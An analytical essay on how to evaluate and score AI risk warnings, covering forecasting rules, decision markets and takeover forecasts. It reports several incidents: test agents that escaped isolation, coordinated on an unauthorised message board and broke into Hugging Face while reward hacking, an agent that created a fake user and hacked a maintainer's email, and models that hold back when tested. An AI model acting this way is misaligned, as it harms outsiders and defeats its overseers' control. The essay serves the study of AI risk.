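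*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. So AI was giving novices a lot of knowledge, but in mid-2025 that had not yet turned into much practical skill. The laboratory trial is good evidence that the AI of that time could not replace training, but it doesn't show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 could.

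The absence of a biological attack is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. Terrorists have seldom tried to use biological weapons on a large scale. If there were normally one serious attempt per decade and AI doubled that rate, there would still be a 55% chance of no attempt in three years. Safeguards may also have prevented attacks. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*), but we don't know whether the people it blocked could have made a weapon.

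It is therefore still unclear whether the warning was right. We would learn more from a new laboratory trial of current models with their safeguards switched off than from several more years without an attack. Amodei's timing would look wrong if novices still gained little, but a large gain would make the warning look sound and the case for the safeguards much stronger.

### The cyberattack expected within a year

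In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. This was not an official forecast by the companies. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

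Other people gave different warnings that autumn. According to Veiga, Amodei warned in September that large groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could become capable of seizing control of the internet within 6 to 12 months if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor quoted in *Preparedness* (Vighi, 2026), spoke of something "potentially as dramatic as Covid" but gave no date. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that both supporters and critics of AI expected cyber disruptions to become a normal part of life. Frequent disruptions could make that last prediction correct even without a catastrophe.

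In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that people have been predicting this kind of disaster for 30 years. In a 1996 RAND exercise, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson observes that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response. Lawson also thinks companies use such scenarios to influence Congress. Curi's report supports this, since the executives want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. But they could have that motive and still be right about the danger.

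The 30-year record is good evidence against the 1990s view that a national collapse was imminent, but it does not show that cyberattacks are harmless. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and in 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. The record may also be a poor guide to the next few years, because past success is weaker evidence when conditions have changed, as they had when the space shuttle launched in unusual cold. Attackers once needed a great deal of time to understand the machinery in a power station or waterworks, but AI has drastically reduced that time, according to experts cited in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026).

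Sabin reports on an August 2026 open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations said there were only months left to prepare. The signatories asked everyone to fix their worst weaknesses but did not commit themselves to any spending or deadlines. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), security experts think that established security measures can largely control the danger. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because both want organisations to improve their ordinary defences. If those defences work, the experts will have been right about the remedy, but this will not show that there was no hazard.

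There have been smaller attacks. Sabin mentions one on American water systems that apparently used an AI-written script. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. These attacks support the claim that AI helps criminals, but neither comes close to the catastrophe the executives were planning for.

The insiders' prediction may be hard to judge even in October 2027. They did not say how large a "major event" would be or how likely they thought it was. Attackers increasingly use AI routinely, so it will probably play some part in any serious cyberattack. An attack should count in the prediction's favor only if investigators show that it would have been much harder without AI. If nothing happens, we will need to know what defenders did in the meantime, and whether they stopped any attacks that could have caused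 a major shutdown.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some AI warnings have been followed by the kind of event they described. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, warned that within five years people might use artificial speech to impersonate others. The next year, fraudsters apparently copied an executive's voice to steal €220,000 from a British energy company. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with fake colleagues.

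In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. It was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, which lasted several days. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), working together let the agents pursue goals they could not have achieved alone.

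METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This fits a warning that Amodei and other researchers gave ten years earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described "reward hacking", in which an AI system finds a way to get a high score without doing what its designers intended. The incident confirms that agents can pursue a score in ways that harm outsiders, and that they can coordinate despite their developers' attempts to keep them apart. The problem is not peculiar to one company's methods. Veiga reports that Anthropic disclosed break-ins by three of its models at three other organisations during tests, and that Meta reported a similar case in August.

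Strom argues that the agents did not go rogue, because they did what OpenAI had told them to in a defective "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain them. He is right that people share the blame. The containment failed, and some observers noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of their models' guardrails for the tests. But OpenAI had not told the agents to set up a message board or attack another company. An agent that can do this much damage while trying to complete a test is dangerous even without bad intentions. Strom also suggests that the incidents were staged, but admits there is no direct proof.

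People who said AI agents would never do such things without a human attacker were wrong. The incident is much weaker evidence about human extinction. The agents do not seem to have been seeking power or trying to hurt anyone. Breaking into one company is also far easier than shutting down a country's power supply, or keeping control of it while people try to take it back. The incident makes some early steps in the catastrophe scenarios more plausible but doesn't show how likely the later ones are.

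It would help to assess the break-in as nuclear regulators assess a near miss, by estimating how likely it was to have ended much worse. Regulators can make that estimate because they know how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has comparable figures for how often AI agents escape from a test, how often they cooperate after escaping, or what they do if the score they are pursuing requires something more harmful. Without those figures, two people can accept everything METR found and still disagree greatly about the chance of catastrophe.

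## How can AI warnings be scored when people act on them?

Forecasters often settle disagreements by writing down probabilities, waiting, and seeing whose were closer. This works for football matches, where a forecast seldom changes the score, but badly for warnings, because people who believe a warning try to stop it from coming true.

Suppose an AI company has built a model that might help hackers shut down a power grid. A warner puts the chance of a major blackout within two years at 30% if the company releases the model without safeguards, and at 3% if it adds them. A sceptic puts the chance at 1% either way. The company adds the safeguards, and there is no blackout.

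### The Brier score

The usual way to mark a forecast like this is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

score = (*f* − *y*)²

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The warner's 3% forecast scores 0.0009 and the sceptic's 1% forecast scores 0.0001, so the sceptic does better. But they hardly disagreed about what would happen with safeguards. They mainly disagreed about what would happen without them, which the warner put at 30% and the sceptic at 1%, and the company never tested that.

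A careless scorer might use the warner's 30% forecast instead, which would give a score of 0.09, or 900 times the sceptic's. Ferguson's critics made the same mistake about COVID-19.

Even the correct scores are very weak evidence of whose forecast was better. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should now be only 50.5% confident in the sceptic's. Even if the warner's forecast was exactly right, the sceptic had a 97% chance of getting the better score, because the warner could score better only if there was a blackout. Over many similar cases, the warner would have the better average score if blackouts followed more than 2% of the time.

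The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a way of marking probability forecasts that gives the best expected mark to a forecaster who states an honest probability. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it.

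The Brier score also penalises people only lightly for dismissing rare disasters. Suppose disaster follows five of 100 warnings. A sceptic who gave each warning a 1% chance of coming true gets an average score of 0.0491, only 3% worse than the 0.0475 of someone who gave each a 5% chance. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Under that rule, the sceptic's average penalty is 21% worse. The logarithmic score therefore shows this kind of overconfidence more clearly, but it can't be used to score the untested 30% either.

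### When a forecast changes the outcome

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions that do affect it "performative". For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Merton's rumour about the solvent bank was also performative, as is a warning that leads people to prevent the harm.

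Companies usually deal with this problem by retraining their prediction models as people's behaviour changes. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on predictions that stay accurate after people respond to them. This could help a bank that makes thousands of loans, but forecasters can't repeat a catastrophe to retrain their models.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is public. They show that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the one with the best expected score is generally not honest. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts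 of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest, because each would make a run exactly that likely. But the system would get its best expected Brier score by announcing that a run was certain. That would make a run about 95% likely and give an expected score of 0.054, against 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%.

Sometimes any forecast will be wrong because people act on it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above one half. If distancing always works and cases always soar without it, a forecast above one half prevents the cases it predicts, and any other forecast lets them happen. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. The warner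 in the blackout example was therefore right to give two numbers.

But giving two numbers doesn't guarantee honesty, as Boeken and colleagues also showed. Suppose the warner privately thinks the risk of a blackout without safeguards is only 10%, and knows the company will add safeguards only if it hears a figure above 20%. If the warner says 10%, the company will release the model without safeguards, and the warner can expect a Brier score of 0.09. If the warner says 30%, the company will add the safeguards, so the exaggerated figure will never be checked. The warner's expected score also improves to 0.029, because a blackout is then rarer and easier to predict.

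A sceptic who understates the risk takes a bigger gamble than a warner who exaggerates it, because a company that listens to the sceptic will release the model without safeguards, which tests the forecast. This doesn't show that warners usually exaggerate, and most of them care about more than their scores. But a good record of forecasting what happens when people take precautions doesn't prove that a warner is honest about what would have happened without them.

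People also want more from a forecast than accuracy. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions of social events are always possible in one technical sense, however much the predictions change people's behaviour, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast of disaster could be extremely accurate because it persuaded everyone to give up.

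### Decision markets

In a decision market, experts predict what would follow from each of several possible actions. The decision maker looks at the predictions, chooses an action, and pays the experts according to how accurately they predicted its results. Predictions about the other actions are void.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues explain how an expert could profit by lying. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%. An expert who thinks A's chance is really 70% can earn money by correcting A's figure, but only if the manager hires A. So the expert pretends that B is incompetent, the manager hires A, who is the worse developer, and the expert earns money for the correction.

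The remedy is to choose the action partly at random. Chen and colleagues proved that a market can reliably reward honest predictions only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Such a market can divide each score by the probability of the action it concerns. If the AI company had a 1% chance of releasing its model without safeguards, the forecasts for that case would count 100 times as much if it happened. On average, the warner's forecasts for release with and without safeguards would then matter equally.

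The lottery would be indefensible for a catastrophic risk. By the warner's figures, that 1% chance would add 0.27 percentage points to the risk of a blackout. The same increase in the risk of a pandemic that killed ten million people would mean 27,000 more deaths on average, just to score the forecasts properly. The company could cut the chance to one in a million, but it would then have to multiply the scores by a million, and whoever paid the experts could face enormous losses. If the harm were human extinction, no one would be alive to receive the payments.

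Choosing at random which warnings to ignore is more reasonable when the harm is small and reversible. For example, a company could switch off a spam filter for a random 1% of users and count the complaints.

Boeken and colleagues suggest two ways to score forecasts without such a lottery. The first rewards forecasters according to how well things turn out for the people they advise, which removes the motive to push those people towards a worse choice. The second estimates how unpredictable the outcome was and subtracts that from the score, but it needs at least two outcomes for each action people take. Neither method would show whether the warner's 30% estimate was accurate.

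*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something people can observe whatever the decision maker does, which is more useful for catastrophic risks. The warner and the sceptic could both predict how often the model, without its safeguards, would take over a laboratory replica of a grid's control system. The company could run that test and still release only the protected version. But the result would matter only as far as success in the laboratory predicts real blackouts, and medical researchers have had trouble finding good proxies of this kind.

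### What to write down before anyone acts

The warner and the sceptic could avoid many later arguments by filling in the same record before the company decides.

| Entry | Warner | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hackers use the model to shut down a power grid | The same |
| Threshold | At least a million homes lose power for 24 hours, and investigators find that the hackers needed AI | The same |
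| Date | 31 December 2028 | The same |
| Measures | The company blocks requests for help with attacking control systems, and outside testers can't get round the block | The same |
| Chance without the measures | 30% | 1% |
| Chance with the measures | 3% | 1% |
| Intermediate sign | 80% chance that the unprotected model takes over the replica in at least half of its attempts by mid-2027 | 10% chance |
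| What would count against the forecast | The model nearly always fails | The model usually succeeds |

The intermediate sign tests the disagreement that the two quiet years left unresolved. If the unprotected model succeeds, the warner's Brier score on that question is 0.04 and the sceptic's is 0.81. If it fails, the scores are 0.64 and 0.01. Neither result proves what would have happened to a real grid, but one side will have a large forecasting error to explain.

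The description of the measures needs the most care. A warner who asks only for "proper safeguards" can claim to have been right whatever happens, by deciding afterwards whether the safeguards were proper. The record should therefore name someone else to judge whether the company adopted the measures. Companies often adopt only some of what a warner asks for, so a third probability for that case would help.

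People who dismiss a warning should have to fill in every line too, because "this is hype" and "the model will be fine" are not forecasts. A sceptic may think that there is no hazard, that the hazard is small, or that the safeguards won't work, and different evidence would count against each view. If a sceptic gives a probability of 1% both with and without safeguards, a laboratory test in which the unprotected model takes over the replica every time should at least raise the estimate without safeguards.

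The record could still be kept only as a formality. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for the field, warns that well-meant checklists can turn into box-ticking. One of its remedies is to have outsiders audit randomly chosen claims, so that a laboratory can't escape scrutiny by presenting its strongest claims as minor ones.

Competitors may also suspect that a company is exaggerating a danger to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), models two AI companies that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to pay for an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, the companies can get stuck requiring so much evidence that even a compelling warning does not make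 them act together. A company that shares only its most alarming evidence can also make its rival trust shared evidence less. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence itself.

The ICML paper also gives a simplified procedure for scoring early warnings, based on a published safety case about "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers' wishes. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This kind of score has a clear advantage over the Brier score because people can examine a safety case before anyone knows whether disaster will follow. But a warning that scores well against one safety case could still be wrong if that case overlooked something important.

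### Substitutes for the missing counterfactual

Testing an AI model's capabilities without safeguards is the closest equivalent to setting a computer's clock forward to 2000 to check for the Y2K bug. Evaluators turn off the model's filters and see what it can do, or what people can do with its help. But even if the model can help with an attack, it's possible that nobody would have tried that attack or that it would have failed for other reasons.

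The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success. A model that takes over the replica has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been given poor tools by the evaluators, or may have been holding back. Such tests can also be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

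Another substitute is to look at less protected models. Anyone can download some AI models and remove their safeguards, and if those models cause no harm, a company's safeguards on a similar model were probably not preventing much. That reasoning worked fairly well for GPT-2 and for political deepfakes. It works less well when the protected model is much more capable, since the weaker one may be harmless only because it is weak. Waiting for the weaker models to catch up would help, but defenders may have fixed the most dangerous flaws by then, partly because of the warning. Criminals also tend to choose the least protected model, so a high rate of misuse of that model would partly reflect who was using it.

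Incident reports can show that predicted behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) rates public posts about apparent scheming from 0 to 9. A post that makes a claim without a transcript, screenshot or link gets a 2, and the highest scores go to serious incidents with unambiguous evidence that others can verify. This is a good way to avoid counting rumours as incidents, but it can't show how common incidents are relative to use. If credible reports double while the number of AI agents in use quadruples, the rate per agent has halved. Companies also decide which of their own incidents to disclose, and a company that searches for incidents more thoroughly will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't.

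### Christiano's warning of an AI takeover

Christiano helped invent a widely used method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A week later he gave more figures in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview in which he spoke as a private citizen.

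| Entry | Christiano's view |
|---|---|
| Hazard and threshold | AI systems are in charge, and nobody can stop them |
| Date | November 2029, with meaningful risk in the first 6 to 12 months |
| Chance at full speed | "Something like a coin flip" over three years, and significantly more than 10% over one year |
| Chance if governments slow development | Still "exceptionally high" over three years |
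| Overall chance | Closer to 10% than to 1% over one year |
| Main measure | Companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft |
| Intermediate sign | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down |

This is much more specific than most warnings of catastrophe, but it needs a number in place of "exceptionally high". The overall figure of about 10% isn't enough to determine that number, because different risks at full speed could produce it. For example, there could be a 50% chance that companies go at full speed, with an 18% risk if they do and 2% if they don't, or an 80% chance, with risks of 12% and 2%. Slowing down cuts the risk by 16 percentage points in the first case and by 10 in the second.

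The record should also use Christiano's own words, so that a critic in 2029 scores his forecasts and not journalists' summaries of them. Wells's subtitle is "AI will probably kill most of us". In the lecture, Christiano said an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die. The most likely cause of death can still have a chance well below 50%, so his statement doesn't support "probably". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, also leaves out how much the figure depends on what developers do.

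Suppose someone begins equally confident in Christiano's estimate of 50% and a sceptic's 1%. If companies go at full speed until November 2029 and there is no takeover, that person should then be only 34% confident in Christiano's figure, which would be significant evidence against the warning. If governments slow development sharply, the absence of a takeover by then will be much weaker evidence. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks fixing the companies' security could take 6 to 12 months. A pause for that purpose might also delay the danger, so the forecast should be recorded with a note on whether such a pause would move its date.

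The warning combines two claims that others can test separately. One is that superintelligence may arrive very soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), some of Christiano's peers also put numbers on rapid progress. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 60%, his Brier score will be 0.16 and Erdil's 0.64 if it happens, or 0.36 for Kokotajlo and 0.04 for Erdil if it doesn't. Erdil's 20% is hardly a dismissal, but it shows that someone who doubts the timing can be as specific as someone who raises the alarm.

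The share of AI research done by AI systems is an earlier sign to watch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying this automation is his main short-term worry. Kokotajlo thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. If AI systems are doing nearly all the research by the end of 2028 and progress has not sped up much, the case for a sudden takeover will look considerably weaker.

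The other claim is that people could not control such systems. As evidence, Christiano described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainers that its request was reasonable, and hacked a maintainer's email. The incident supports the claim that AI agents will sometimes deceive people who get in their way, but it does not show how often they do so, or that far more capable systems would escape everyone's control.

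Evidence against this second claim is harder to specify. Several years of safe work by AI systems far more capable than people would be strong evidence, but a similar record would be stronger evidence that a pump is safe, because an AI system, unlike a pump, could behave well only while someone is watching. People may also disagree about whether the threshold has been reached. Gibbs reports that Christiano expects an AI system resisting a shutdown to create confusion about whether the AI, a company or the government was causing the trouble. The record should therefore include lesser events that investigators could confirm afterwards, such as an AI system keeping control of a company's computers for a week while its staff try to remove it.

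### The cryptography statement

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* appeared on 5 December 2026. The two companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. That month The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to replacements.

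If all this works, nothing visible may happen. Organisations will have paid to replace encryption that no criminal is known to have broken, and some of them will ask why they bothered, as people did after Y2K. The statement also contains a reassurance, and a 2027 without known attacks would fit the reassurance as well as the warning. An attack within a few months that used one of the weaknesses would show that the reassurance was wrong.

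Outsiders can't judge the hazard while the findings are secret, but secrecy doesn't prevent the companies from keeping a record. They could write down the weaknesses, how long an attack would take, and how likely they think it is that someone else will find the same weaknesses by a given date. They could then publish a hash of the document, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Nobody could recover the document from the hash, but when the companies eventually released it, anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that they had not changed a word. (This assumes that the secret weaknesses don't affect the hash function itself.)

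The companies should also explain the secrecy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that when researchers restrict a finding, a committee should record what they are withholding, why, who can see it, and when someone will review the decision. Without a review date, the companies could keep the findings secret indefinitely and still ask for credit. A joint statement from two competitors is somewhat more credible than one from either alone, but it doesn't show that they checked each other's work. Government cryptographers or an independent panel could check the work now.

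This warning will be unusually easy to check in one respect. After everyone has stopped using the old encryption, researchers could still try the attack on test messages, much as the town's engineers could test the scrapped gate. If the attack works in an afternoon, the hazard was real, even if no criminal ever used it. The warning was a false alarm if the attack fails or would take a thousand years, however sensible the warning seemed in 2026.

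Success would still not show that criminals would have found the weakness. The best evidence for whether they would have is how soon other researchers discovered it without help. If a university team found it within six months, the secrecy gained at most six months, and other people could plausibly have found it too. The test may also have to wait a long time. Releasing the details could do harm even years after the switch, because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them once somebody publishes a method.

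### Can anyone refute a conditional warning?

A critic might say that none of this addresses the main problem. The warning "Disaster will follow unless you do as I say" seems impossible to refute, because if people obey and no disaster follows, the warner takes credit for preventing it.

That is true of a warning by itself, but people often don't follow warnings, or follow them only for a while. OpenAI, for example, first withheld the full GPT-2 but later released it. People can also test the steps that are supposed to lead to the harm, as engineers did with embedded chips before 2000.

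The objection also applies to a sceptic who says "it would have been fine anyway", because the quiet years are no better evidence for that claim than for the warner's.

Some conditional warnings will remain impossible to score, such as those about mirror bacteria or an AI system too dangerous to build. The warner can still say which findings would change their estimate and by how much. If no possible finding would change it, other people can judge the warning only by the warner's reputation.
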